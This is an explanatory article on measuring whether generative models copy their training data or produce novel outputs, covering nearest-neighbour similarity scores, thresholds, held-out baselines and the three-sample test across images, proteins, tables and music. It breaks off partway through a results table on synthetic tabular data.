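# Measuring copying and novelty in generative models

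## What counts as copying, and what counts as new?

A generative model is a program that produces examples of some kind of data, such as photographs, sentences, patient records or protein sequences. Its builders fit it to a set of real examples, called the training set, and then use the model to generate outputs. The training set may hold fifty thousand small photographs or, for one family of proteins, as few as sixty-eight sequences. It is a sample from a much larger source, and the builders want outputs that could have come from that source.

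Model builders have only a sample of the distribution they want to model. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) works out what follows for maximum likelihood, the most common way of fitting a model. This method adjusts the model until it assigns the highest possible probability to the training examples, so its objective depends only on those examples. A model flexible enough to represent any distribution would reach the optimum by putting all its probability on the training examples, and would then generate only those examples. Actual models produce other things because their design, limited size and training prevent them from reaching that optimum.

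A generator that reproduces medical scans can compromise patients' privacy. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* warns that facial features in a brain MRI may identify a patient even after a hospital has removed the name. Reproducing protected pictures or text raises the question of copyright. A copy can also be mistaken for a discovery. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, identified the showcase compound from MatterGen, Microsoft's generator of crystal structures, as a material that chemists first described in 1971 and that was in the training data.

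Resemblance alone does not prove copying, because real examples resemble one another too. A newly written 3 will look much like some 3 in any large collection of handwritten digits. Researchers therefore use held-out data, which are real examples from the same source that the generator never had access to, to measure how close a new real example normally comes to the training set.

They also need a sensible way to measure closeness, which raw data often lack. Distances between pixel values, for example, match human judgements of likeness poorly. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, used a neural network to compress digit images of 784 pixels into lists of 64 numbers, then measured distances between the lists. Such a list, which represents an image, text or sequence so that similar items lie close together, is called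 an embedding.

### The simplest generator

The kernel density estimate, or KDE, can copy, invent or produce rubbish depending on a single number. To draw an output, pick a training example at random and add Gaussian noise (random amounts that follow the bell curve) of width σ to each of its coordinates. With n training examples x₁ to xₙ, each a list of d numbers, the probability density of an output x is

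q_σ(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (2πσ²)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the straight-line distance from x to training example i. The formula puts a hill of probability over every training example, gives all the hills the same width, and averages them.

Meehan and colleagues tried this on "moons", an artificial data set of points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents. At σ = 0.01, the KDE effectively reproduces the training points. At σ = 0.13, it is close to the best fit, and its outputs fill in the crescents between the training points. At σ = 0.5, the noise blurs the crescents badly.

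The training examples alone are not enough to choose the right width. Each one sits at the top of its own hill, which grows taller without limit as σ shrinks, so the likelihood of the training set is greatest at a width of zero. Held-out points show why that width is too small. Suppose one lies 0.05 from its nearest training point. With σ = 0.01, the hill over that neighbour has fallen to about four millionths of its peak, so the KDE assigns almost no density to an ordinary real point. With σ = 0.13, the hill is still at 93% of its peak.

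Noise of a given width also moves an example farther in spaces with more dimensions. The average squared distance between an output and the example it started from is dσ², so noise of width 0.13 moves a point in the plane by about 0.18 and a 784-pixel image by about 3.6.

The KDE matters because far more elaborate generators turn into it at the limit. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, starts from random noise and removes it in steps with a neural network. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out that a network with a perfect score on its training objective would learn a mixture of Gaussians centred on the training examples, and sampling from it would give near-exact copies. The Gaussians narrow with each step, so by the last one an output is almost identical to a training example. In practice, networks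 fall well short of a perfect score, and by different amounts in different parts of the data. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and found that the same model could produce both copies and new images. The copies came mostly from isolated training images, ones with few close neighbours. Whether a model copies may therefore depend on which part of the data is being considered.

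### Replay and noise

As σ shrinks to zero, the KDE becomes replay, a generator that returns randomly chosen training examples unchanged. A run of n draws from n examples returns only about 63% of the set, because some examples come up more than once. As σ grows without limit, the output becomes pure noise. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) used white noise and a lookup table of training images to show how evaluations mislead. Both generators are good reference points for any score because nobody disputes that replay only copies and that noise is worthless.

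Alswaidan and Varner (2026), in *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy*, measure both novelty and diversity. They took 100 images of a handwritten 3 and drew 150 outputs from each of several generators. Both scores use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The novelty score is one minus the highest cosine similarity between an output and any training example. Diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs.

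| Generator | Novelty | Diversity | Match to real 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.000 | 0.459 | Good: every output is a real 3 |
| KDE, σ about 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.450 | Good: real 3s under faint noise |
| Noise | 0.938 | 0.991 | None: no output is a 3 |

The noise row comes from a diffusion model that learned nothing usable from so few images; Alswaidan and Varner could not distinguish its outputs from pure noise. It has the highest novelty and diversity in the comparison, since two random directions in 784 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Replay returns the training images, so it is about as diverse as they are. A test of whether the outputs as a whole match the real data easily rejects noise but accepts replay, and Meehan and colleagues observed that most of the tests then in use would pass a generator that only reproduced its training set.

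The novelty score in the KDE row can be estimated from the noise width σ. Alswaidan and Varner scaled every image to length 1. In 784 dimensions, the noise has a length of about 28σ and is nearly perpendicular to the image, so the cosine similarity between an output and its source is about 1/√(1 + 784σ²). At the width in the table, this gives a novelty of 0.004, which matches their measurement. At σ = 0.036, the noise is as strong as the image and novelty rises to 0.29. That would be higher than the 0.214 scored by the best trained generator in their comparison, even though every output would still be a copied digit with noise added.

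### Three ways to go wrong

People often use "overfitting" for largely unrelated faults. By Meehan and colleagues' definitions, a generator copies when its outputs, in at least some part of the data, are systematically closer to the training examples than fresh real examples are. It over-represents a part of the data when too large a share of its outputs falls there, and it underfits when its outputs are farther from the training examples than fresh real examples are.

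Suppose half the real pictures show cats and half show dogs. A generator that draws only cats, all excellent and entirely new, over-represents cats without copying. A generator that replays the training set copies everything but keeps cats and dogs in the same proportions, so it over-represents neither. A kernel density estimate (KDE) with a very large bandwidth σ underfits. A generator can also copy its cats and draw its dogs badly, in which case the average distance to the training set may look normal.

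*A Theoretical Analysis of Memory and Overfitting Phenomena in Stochastic Interpolation Models* (2026) similarly defines overfitting as outputs that fall too close to the training set and underfitting as outputs that fall far from the data distribution. But outputs can be too close to the training set without reproducing it. For *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026), researchers trained two other kinds of generator on CIFAR-10 photographs: a variational autoencoder, which compresses images and learns to rebuild them, and an adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Both tested as overfitted after training on 200 images (p = 0.025 and 0.015) and as sound after training on all 50,000. Yet none of the study's thirteen models of these two kinds produced an output within a quarter of the usual distance between training images.

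By the definition of Meehan and colleagues, a generator can be "copying" even if none of its outputs looks like a copy. Outputs being too close to the training data on average is a separate finding from an individual near-duplicate, and the two need separate measurements.

### New is not the same as good

Marion and Wu distinguish novelty, which means that outputs are not copies of training data, from fidelity, which means that outputs are of good quality and follow the real distribution. A generator needs both to be useful, because pure noise is perfectly novel but has no fidelity, and a model that copies its training data has high fidelity but no novelty.

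Likelihood on held-out data is very low for a generator that only replays its training data, but it can be high for one that replays most of the time. Theis and colleagues showed the problem by mixing a good model p with a worthless one q, such as white noise. If a generator uses p for 1% of its outputs and q for the other 99%, the probability it assigns to any real image is at least 0.01 times what p assigns, so its log-likelihood drops by at most log 100, about 4.61. Good models of 32 by 32 pixel photographs can differ by thousands on the same scale, so this loss is negligible even though 99% of the outputs are noise. The same bound holds if q replays training images, so a generator can copy 99% of the time with almost no drop in likelihood. Many modern generators cannot compute a likelihood at all, so most of the work has to rely on their outputs.

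Deciding what counts as "new" also takes care, as the MatterGen case shows. The developers compared each prediction with a reference collection that included the old compound, but the comparison missed the match. MatterGen had proposed a crystal in which tantalum and chromium atoms occupy separate sites. In the real material the two metals share the same sites, and the structure that the developers published looks different from the old one until it is rotated by 90 degrees. Juelsholt grants that nobody had reported the exact proportions before, one part tantalum to two parts chromium. But they are one point in a well-known continuous series of mixtures, and any such series contains endless unreported points. Chemists disagree about whether an unreported point counts as a new material; Juelsholt thinks this one does not, on any reasonable definition. A novelty score measures only distance,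 so somebody still has to decide which differences matter.

### Temperature

Many generators have a setting that moves them towards safe, repetitive outputs or towards wild ones without any retraining. This is the sampling temperature, T. Take a language model that must choose the next word and has given each candidate i a score zᵢ. It picks candidate i with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

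With three candidates that score 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| T | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Raising a candidate's score by one point multiplies its odds by exp(1/T), where T is the temperature. That factor is about 7.4 at T = 0.5, 2.7 at T = 1 and 1.6 at T = 2. Changing T never changes the order of the candidates. As T approaches zero, the top candidate's probability approaches 1, and as T grows, the three probabilities approach one third each.

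Other generators use an energy function E(x), which is low for plausible outputs and high for implausible ones. In this approach, which comes from physics, p(x) is proportional to exp(−βE(x)), where β = 1/T is the inverse temperature. If a candidate's energy is minus its score, this is the same rule as for words. A high β concentrates the probability on the outputs with the lowest energy, and at β = 0 the energy has no effect.

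The KDE can also be described in terms of temperature. If a single training example x₁ has energy E(x) = ½‖x − x₁‖², half the squared distance from it, then exp(−βE) is a Gaussian around the example with σ² = T. The widths of 0.01, 0.13 and 0.5 on the moons therefore correspond to temperatures of 0.0001, 0.017 and 0.25. Alswaidan and Varner's sampler has a more elaborate energy with valleys near the stored examples, but it too retrieves at low temperature and explores at high temperature. Temperatures can't be compared directly between generators, because only the product βE matters, and doubling every energy has the same effect as halving the temperature. To get varied outputs, for example, Alswaidan and Varner set β to 200 for handwritten digits and to 8 for proteins.

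## How is the closest training example found?

Most tests for copying rest on the same calculation. For each output, the evaluator finds the training example that it most resembles and records how alike the two are. This takes five steps:

1. Turn every output and training example into a form that a program can compare, such as a string of letters or an embedding.
2. Choose a distance or a similarity.
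3. Compare each output with every example in the set.
4. Keep the best match and discard the rest.
5. Reduce the scores of all the outputs to a mean, a percentile or a histogram.

For an output y and training examples x₁ to xₙ, step 4 gives

s(y) = maxᵢ sim(y, xᵢ)  or  d(y) = minᵢ dist(y, xᵢ)

A copy has a high similarity s or a low distance d. The choices behind these two formulas vary by type of data.

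### Sequences

Biologists compare proteins by sequence identity, the fraction of aligned positions at which two sequences have the same letter. Each letter stands for one amino acid. An alignment program lines the sequences up and inserts gaps where one of them seems to have lost or gained a letter. Take an invented training sequence of eight letters and a generated one of seven:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
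|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | M | K | T | A | Y | I | A | K |
| Output | M | K | S | A | Y | – | A | K |
| Same letter? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | gap | yes | yes |

Seven positions hold a letter in both sequences and six of those agree, so the identity is 6/7, or 86%. Some programs divide by all eight columns and would report 75%. If anything above 80% counts as a replica, the choice of denominator determines whether this sequence does. Comparing the letters position by position without aligning them first gives only 4/7, or 57%, because the missing letter shifts all the later ones by one position.

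Suppose the training set also contains MRTGYLSK, which matches the output at only three of seven aligned letters, or 43%. The score is still 86% because it uses only the highest match.

*LineageFlow* (2026) applies this to a generator that makes new members of known protein families by mutating a reconstructed ancestor. The search covered about nine million natural sequences and used MMseqs2, a program that shortlists likely matches before aligning them. Generated proteins averaged 62% identity to their closest match, compared with 85% for held-out natural proteins. About 86% of the generated proteins had less than 80% identity to any sequence in the corpus, and 49% had less than 60%.

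They scored only outputs with a confidently predicted structure, which stops random strings of amino acids from counting as highly novel. Two rival generators got no score because MMseqs2 found no match for any of their outputs that passed this filter. The missing scores probably don't reflect great originality, since a separate test placed none of either generator's sequences in the intended family.

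### Embeddings and the novelty score

When the examples are lists of numbers, the usual choice is cosine similarity. Written as a formula, the novelty score is

novelty(y) = 1 − maxᵢ (y · xᵢ) / (‖y‖ ‖xᵢ‖)

With training examples (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output (0.8, 0.6) has cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, so its novelty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The output (1.6, 1.2) also scores 0.2, because cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length. A half-brightness copy of a training photograph therefore has a novelty of zero, although its Euclidean distance from the original is large.

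The score takes little computation for some generators. Alswaidan and Varner's sampler keeps its training examples in memory and weights all of them by their similarity to the current state at every step. Finding the example closest to the final output therefore takes about as much computation as one more step.

### Records in tables

The standard score for tables, whose rows may mix numbers with categories, is the distance to closest record. One common version adds the squared differences between the numbers to the count of categories that don't match, then takes the square root of the total.

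The variables need a common scale before distances are compared. Suppose a generator produces a smoker aged 42 with an income of $50,000. Training record A is a smoker aged 40 who earns $52,000, and record B is a non-smoker aged 42 who earns $50,000. In raw units, with smoking coded as 0 or 1, B is closest because it is 1 away, while A is about 2,000 away, almost entirely because of income. If we divide ages by 100 and incomes by 200,000, A becomes the closest at about 0.02, while B is still 1 away. A privacy reviewer might still worry more about B, because the output repeats its exact age and income.

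*TabKDE* (Alishahi, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of units by replacing each value with its rank, the fraction of training values that are no larger. It also gives each category a number based on where its rows tend to lie along the main direction of variation in the numerical columns. Categories with similar rows then end up close together, whereas the 0/1 rule treats every mismatch alike. The researchers note that a distance of zero may indicate an identical record and so a serious privacy risk. It may also be a coincidence, particularly in a table with few columns and broad categories.

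TabKDE is a kernel density estimate that draws the size of its noise from the closest-record distances between random halves or other splits of the training data. A good score on closest-record distance is therefore partly a result of its design.

### Images, protein structures and melodies

For images, evaluators usually compare embeddings, often from CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in one shared space. *Safer Prompts* (2025) computed the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings and treated values above 0.85 as a high risk of infringement. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) uses the distance to the third nearest real image instead of the nearest. This measure is less sensitive to a few odd images in the real data, but it can miss a copy, because an exact replica of an isolated photograph has a distance of zero to its source and an ordinary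 distance to the third nearest image.

Protein structures call for a different comparison, because proteins with quite different sequences can fold into the same shape. The TM-score superimposes two structures as well as possible and then adds up how closely the paired amino acids coincide:

TM = max (1/L) · Σᵢ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the two members of pair i, L is the length of one of the proteins, and the maximum is over ways of superimposing the two proteins. The constant d₀ grows with L so that length alone does not change the score. At 100 amino acids, d₀ is about 3.7 ångströms, and a pair that far apart contributes half as much as a pair that coincides exactly. A score of 1 means identical structures, and scores above 0.5 usually mean the same overall fold. Novelty is judged by the output's highest TM-score against any known structure. The score depends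 on which protein's length is used for L. An output of 100 amino acids that exactly matches half of a 200-amino-acid protein scores 1 if L is the output's length and 0.5 if L is the other protein's.

For music, *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (Ou and Wang, 2025) compares the melody of each generated song with that of every song in the training set and keeps the highest similarity. It represents each melody as a string and defines similarity as one minus the word error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the reference string. Because the score covers whole songs, one copied chorus in an otherwise new song barely raises it. The score also ignores the accompaniment and can miss a tune copied into another key, since the pitch of every note changes.

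### How the representation changes the verdict

Pixel distance can fail to detect a copy after a very simple change. If a row of eight pixels alternates between black (0) and white (1), shifting it by one pixel flips every value, so the shifted copy is as far from the original as any row can be. A plain grey row, with 0.5 everywhere, is only half as far away, so pixel distance ranks it as a closer match than the shifted copy.

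Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SolidMark*, found a related bias in real outputs. They ranked 5,000 images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 by a pixel distance that already included a correction for this problem. The images ranked closest to the training set were mostly blurry and nearly monochrome. They resembled other plain images but didn't reproduce anything specific.

Embeddings are less sensitive to small shifts, but they can discard the detail that a generator copied. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) tested this on images they made from known sources. For one set, they kept a square patch of a real photograph and had a diffusion model fill in the other 80%. They then measured how well each of ten networks found the sources. The results below compare the mean average precision of CLIP and SSCD, a network trained to detect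 copies. The score is 100 when the correct matches always rank first.

| Task | CLIP | SSCD |
|---|---|---|
| Find the source of a copied patch | 8.8 | 96.1 |
| Find the source of a copied half, cut along the diagonal | 47.5 | 99.9 |
| Find other photographs of the same Paris landmark | 68.9 | 45.8 |

CLIP is good at matching pictures that show the same thing but poor at matching pictures that share a piece of the same image. A low CLIP similarity is therefore weak evidence that a generator has not copied part of a picture. Kriplani and colleagues advise using SSCD only on data that resemble its training images.

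Copied fragments also create a geometric problem. Suppose an output combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another. It should be close to both sources, but if distances obey the triangle inequality, the two photographs must then be fairly close to each other, even though they have nothing in common. Somepalli and colleagues avoided this by cutting each embedding into chunks, comparing corresponding chunks, and keeping the highest similarity. One chunk can then match the car and another the tree. With this change, a network called DINO scored 95.9 on the patch task, about the same as SSCD.

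*Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (Pu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared seven distance measures for finding the nearest training shape to each of 133 generated chairs, cars, aeroplanes and tables. A match counted as correct if a person judged the two shapes nearly identical. The light field distance, an older method that compares an object's silhouettes from ten viewpoints, performed best. Networks trained on ordinary images did poorly. The researchers left out shapes for which none of the seven methods found a lookalike, so the test does not show how many copies all seven missed.

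The choice of representation can greatly affect the result. Pu and colleagues gave one 3D generator 2,500 captions from its training set and checked how often the training shape nearest to the output was the one that the caption described. According to the supplement to *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, this happened 22% of the time with a general image network called DINOv2, 33% with SSCD and 46% with light field distance. They also computed a statistic that is negative when outputs lie closer to the training set than held-out shapes do. For the same generator it was 15.7 with DINOv2, 2.5 with SSCD and −5.6 with light field distance, so only the most accurate of the three representations indicated copying.

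A search can account for some changes that hide a copy. When Pu and colleagues trained a generator on shapes rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, they measured each output's distance to the training shapes in all four orientations and kept the smallest. Such a search only covers the changes that someone has thought to include, as the MatterGen case showed.

Some evidence suggests that the choice matters less. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) compares two CLIP networks, one much larger than the other, and finds a strong correlation between their measurements of how similar test images are to their nearest training images. But both networks learned from captions in the same way, so they may well miss the same things. The 3D results suggest that the kind of representation matters much more than the size of the network.

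### Which examples to search

A search cannot detect a copy if its source is outside the set being searched. Somepalli and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator first trained on more than two billion images, but could search only 12 million of them, about 0.6%. Even that took about 108 billion comparisons for 9,000 outputs. The model produced a recognisable version of Munch's *The Scream*, but the search missed it because the painting was in another part of the training data. The estimate of copying is therefore too low. Scaling it up would not correct it, because the 12 million images were not a random sample and many appeared in the set more than once.

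The size of the reference set affects the score even when no examples are missing. Adding an example can raise an output's best similarity but never lower it. For data spread smoothly over d dimensions, the distance to the nearest of n examples shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). A hundred times more data cuts that distance by about 90% in two dimensions but only about 7% in 64. Two novelty scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same reference set, or at least sets of similar size and content.

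*LineageFlow* compares its model with ProtBFN, a protein generator whose outputs had an average identity of 52% to their closest match, against 62% for LineageFlow. But the paper measured ProtBFN against its own training corpus of 71 million sequences, about eight times larger than the corpus used for LineageFlow. A larger corpus would normally raise identity, so the difference in novelty may be greater than these figures suggest. However, the two corpora also differ in content, and ProtBFN could not target particular protein families.

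Researchers who want to know whether a generator copies should search its training data, but before announcing a new protein or material they should search everything the field has recorded, because the training data are only part of it. A protein unlike anything in LineageFlow's corpus may still exist in an organism that the corpus leaves out, in which case the generator has rediscovered it without copying it.

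### From thousands of scores to a few numbers

An average can hide exact copies. For example, suppose three generators each produce 1,000 proteins. Every original output has 60% identity to its closest training example, and every copy has 100%.

| Copies among 1,000 outputs | Mean identity | 95th percentile | Highest | Share at or above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 60.4% | 60% | 100% | 1% |
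| 100 | 64.0% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Ten copies move the mean by less than half a point, which would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. The 95th percentile, the score that 95% of outputs do not exceed, doesn't reveal them either. The highest score shows that at least one copy exists, but not whether there are ten or a hundred. Only the share of outputs above a threshold gives the number of copies, and that number depends on the threshold chosen. With a 90% threshold, for example, an output with 89% identity would not count.

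Real generators show the same pattern. Somepalli and colleagues trained one diffusion model on 300 celebrity photographs and another on 3,000, then generated 10,000 images from each. With 300 photographs, nearly all the outputs were extremely close to a training image. With 3,000, the histogram of similarities shifted sharply downwards, but some outputs were still blatant copies. The mean similarity would have fallen without revealing those copies.

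Researchers have often used the 95th percentile of scores to test ways to reduce copying, but Kriplani and colleagues show how it can mislead. In their example, a remedy removes much of the copying above the 96th percentile but leaves the 95th percentile unchanged. They recommend counting the outputs beyond several thresholds, since a single threshold gives little information about how the scores are distributed around it.

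Thresholds do not carry over well from one case to another. The 0.85 in *Safer Prompts* applies to CLIP embeddings, and the same number would mean something else for SSCD. Somepalli and colleagues saw a significant amount of copying among the 1.88% of Stable Diffusion images with an SSCD similarity above 0.5. They found no copies from a generator trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even among the most similar pairs, whose scores stayed below 0.65. Some ImageNet categories, such as theatre curtains, contain pictures that all look much alike. An evaluator needs to look at the pairs just above and below a threshold before relying on it.

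## Are the outputs closer to the training data than fresh real data would be?

A similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline from real data. LineageFlow's average identity of 62% is well below the 85% average for held-out natural proteins, but without that comparison it could look like heavy copying. The baseline also differs between protein families.

An exact match can also occur without copying. Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, point out that real tables contain duplicate rows, so a good synthetic table should match some training rows exactly. A program that filled in values at random would also eventually produce a real record. Deleting the matches before publication makes privacy worse, because if a very large synthetic table contains every plausible record except one, a reader can infer that the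 missing record was in the training data.

The baseline is the distance from held-out data to the training set. A generator that has learned the real distribution should produce outputs at about the same distance.

### The three-sample test

Meehan and colleagues turned this idea into a test that uses three sets: the training set T, n held-out examples and m outputs. For each held-out example and each output x, the evaluator computes the squared distance to the closest training example:

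d(x) = min over t in T of ‖x − t‖²

The held-out distances form a list A and the generated distances a list B. The quantity of interest is

Δ = Pr(B > A)

which is the probability that a randomly chosen output lies farther from the training set than a randomly chosen held-out example. Δ is one half for a generator that matches the real distribution. It is 0 for replay, because every copy has a distance of zero, and close to 1 for noise. A value well below one half points to copying, and a value well above it points to underfitting.

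Suppose the held-out distances are 3, 4 and 6 and the generated distances are 1, 2 and 5. The table shows whether the output is farther from the training data in each of the nine pairs.

| | Held-out 3 | Held-out 4 | Held-out 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated 1 | no | no | no |
| Generated 2 | no | no | no |
| Generated 5 | yes | yes | no |

The output is farther in two of nine pairs, so Δ is about 0.22, which points to copying. Δ depends on how often the outputs are closer, not by how much, so a single bad output has a limited effect on it. If the generated distance of 5 were 500, the average generated distance would rise from 2.7 to 168, far above the held-out average of 4.3, but Δ would only rise to 3/9, or 0.33.

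The number of pairs in which the output is farther is the Mann-Whitney U statistic. With 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 outputs there are 100 million pairs, so programs use a shortcut:

1. Sort all n + m distances together and number them from 1, starting with the smallest.
2. Add up the ranks of the outputs to get R.
3. Compute U = R − m(m + 1)/2.

In the example, the outputs have ranks 1, 2 and 5, so R = 8 and U = 8 − 6 = 2. The z-score then compares U with the value expected from a perfect generator, mn/2, in units of the standard deviation:

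Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

Here Z = (2 − 4.5)/2.29 = −1.09, which is weak evidence because shuffling the six distances at random would give two or fewer such pairs one time in five. Comparing Z with the normal curve also requires more than 20 distances in each list.

With 300 held-out examples and 300 outputs, the same Δ of 0.22 would give a Z of −11.8, so Z depends on both the size of the effect and the amount of data. Pu and colleagues tested LAS-Diffusion, a generator of 3D shapes, with 100 generated chairs and 100 held-out ones. It scored −7.02, which corresponds to a Δ of about 0.21. The 3D generator that they tested with 2,500 captions scored −5.6, but with 2,500 shapes in each list that corresponds to a Δ of about 0.45. Despite the similar z-scores, LAS-Diffusion's outputs were much closer to the training set than real shapes are, while the other generator's were only slightly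 closer. Pu and colleagues therefore compare z-scores only between models tested with the same numbers of shapes.

The test also has a link to the KDE. Meehan and colleagues proved that the width σ with the highest likelihood on fresh data satisfies

average over fresh real points of Σₜ w(t|x) ‖x − t‖² = dσ²

where d is the number of dimensions and w(t|x) is the probability that training example t was the source of point x. The right-hand side is the average squared distance between an output and its source. At the best width, then, fresh real points are as far from the training examples as the KDE's own outputs are. Unless σ is large, nearly all the weight falls on the closest example, so Δ should be near one half at the best width.

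### Dividing the data into cells

To detect a generator that copies only in some parts of the data, Meehan and colleagues divide the data into cells with k-means, an algorithm that groups the training examples around k centres. They sort the held-out examples and the outputs into the same cells, compute Z separately in each one, and average:

C_T = Σ P(π) · Z(π) / Σ P(π)

P(π) is the share of held-out examples in cell π. The sums leave out cells with too few outputs for a reliable score. Suppose three cells hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the held-out examples and have z-scores of −6, −1 and +4. Then C_T = −3.0 − 0.3 + 0.8 = −2.5.

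Because C_T is an average, underfitting in one cell can still cancel copying in another. Two cells of equal weight with scores of −6 and +6 give a C_T of zero, even though Meehan and colleagues define a generator as copying if it copies in any region. The individual cell scores reveal these differences. One variational autoencoder scored −8.54 in one cell of handwritten digits and +3.30 in another.

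C_T also doesn't measure how many outputs fall in each cell. If a generator never produces dogs, the average leaves out the cell containing dogs. Meehan and colleagues use a separate test for this, which compares each cell's share of the outputs with its share of the held-out examples.

### From copier to blur

To check the test, Meehan and colleagues began with the KDE and the "moons" data, using 2,000 training points and 1,000 held-out points. They varied σ from 0.001, where the KDE nearly reproduces its training points, to 10, where it blurs the data, and drew ten sets of 1,000 outputs at each σ.

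Researchers first tried methods that compare outputs with the training data and use no held-out set. One was the Fréchet distance, which Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, describes as one of the two most common measures for generative adversarial networks. It fits one Gaussian to the real data and another to the outputs, usually after an image network has embedded both, and measures the distance between them. Another method sorts the outputs and the training data into bins and compares the counts. A third, precision and recall, measures how much each distribution covers the other.

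All three methods gave practically the same result at every width below the best one. Replay has almost the same mean, covariance and bin counts as the training set, so these methods can't detect it. C_T was close to zero at the best width, fell sharply at smaller widths and rose sharply at larger ones.

Two other tests did little better. The two-sample nearest-neighbour test mixes equal numbers of training points and outputs and measures how often a point's nearest neighbour comes from its own group. The ideal result is one half, and copying should push it towards zero, because each copy sits next to its source. But when the training set is larger than the set of outputs, the evaluator has to use a random sample of it, which leaves out most of the sources. The result changed only slightly as the KDE began to copy its training data. The second test, a kernel test that other researchers had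 adopted to detect overfitting, uses held-out data but did not detect the copying at all.

The gap between the KDE's likelihood on training points and on held-out points did reveal copying. It was insensitive to underfitting, however.

Meehan and colleagues ran a harder test on handwritten digits, using 50,000 training images, 10,000 held-out images and 10,000 outputs. C_T again moved clearly from negative to positive as σ grew, but it was negative at the best width, indicating slight overfitting. C_T changed sign over a fairly narrow range of widths, where it was between about −13 and 13, and that range included the best width. A moderately negative C_T therefore doesn't prove that a model is bad.

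The nearest-neighbour test failed on the digits. It could use only 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, so the source images for four out of five copies were missing from the comparison. The models that copied most scored closest to the ideal.

Meehan and colleagues then trained twenty variational autoencoders, a type of neural network, on the digits. Each network compressed an image into between 5 and 100 numbers, and those that used more numbers also had wider layers. C_T was below zero for the largest networks and above zero for the smallest. The networks with a C_T near zero also had the highest lower bounds on held-out likelihood. The difference between the bound on training images and the bound on held-out images, a common sign of overfitting, did not distinguish the large networks from the small ones.

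### BigGAN and the shortage of held-out images

The largest experiment used BigGAN, an adversarial network that can generate images from any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It starts each image from a list of normally distributed random numbers and resamples any whose magnitude exceeds a truncation threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the images look better but vary less.

Meehan and colleagues tested coffee, soap bubbles and schooners, with 1,300 training images and 2,000 outputs for each category. C_T stayed well below zero until the threshold was nearly at its maximum, so at lower thresholds the outputs were closer to the training images than real photographs usually are. The outputs and the real images were roughly similar overall by Fréchet distance.

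The weak point is the held-out data. ImageNet supplies only 50 such images per category, which limited the researchers to three cells. That leaves about 17 held-out images in an average cell, fewer than the 20 that the normal approximation requires. The scores they show for individual cells, at a threshold of 2, are small:

| Category | Copied cell | Underfitted cell |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | −1.46 | +1.40 |
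| Soap bubbles | −1.00 | +0.71 |

None of these would be significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a score beyond about ±1.96. In the underfitted soap-bubble cell, the generated people were highly distorted, which supports the positive score. For schooners, the outputs in the underfitted cell looked almost the same as those in the copied one, and Meehan and colleagues suspect that three cells were too few. C_T was negative at nearly every threshold, but every threshold used the same 50 held-out images per category, so an unrepresentative set would have shifted all the results in the same direction.

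### A simpler measure for tables

Platzer and Reutterer designed a measure for tables of mixed data types that needs no z-score. They split the real records at random into two halves and train the generator on one. For each synthetic record, they find the closest record in each half and note which half is closer, splitting ties equally. The measure is the share of synthetic records closer to the training half, and the target is 50%. To measure distance, they group the values in each column into categories and count the columns in which two records differ.

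Meehan and colleagues' three-sample test compares outputs with held-out examples by their distance to the training set. Platzer and Reutterer instead compare the training half of the data with the held-out half by their distance to the outputs.

They ran seven generators on four public data sets and drew 50,000 records each time. They also made noisy copies of the training data by replacing a set fraction of the values with values from other records. The table gives some of their results for "adult", a data set of 48,842 records with 15 columns. The last column is the average error in the frequencies of combinations of values across three columns, such as age group, education and marital status.

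| Synthetic data | Share closer to training half | Average distance to closest training record | Three-way error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real held-out records | 50.0% | 2.27 | 2.1% |
| synthpop | 58.0% | 2.14 | 1.9% |
| MOSTLY AI | 50.6% | 2.34 | 2.4% |
| Gaussian copula | 50.0% | 5.54 | 45.0% |
| Training records, 10% of values replaced | 94.3% | 0.84 | 3.0% |
| Training records, 50% replaced | 59.2% | 3.24 | 10.6% |
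| Training records, 90% replaced | 49.8% | 3.84 | 13.9% |

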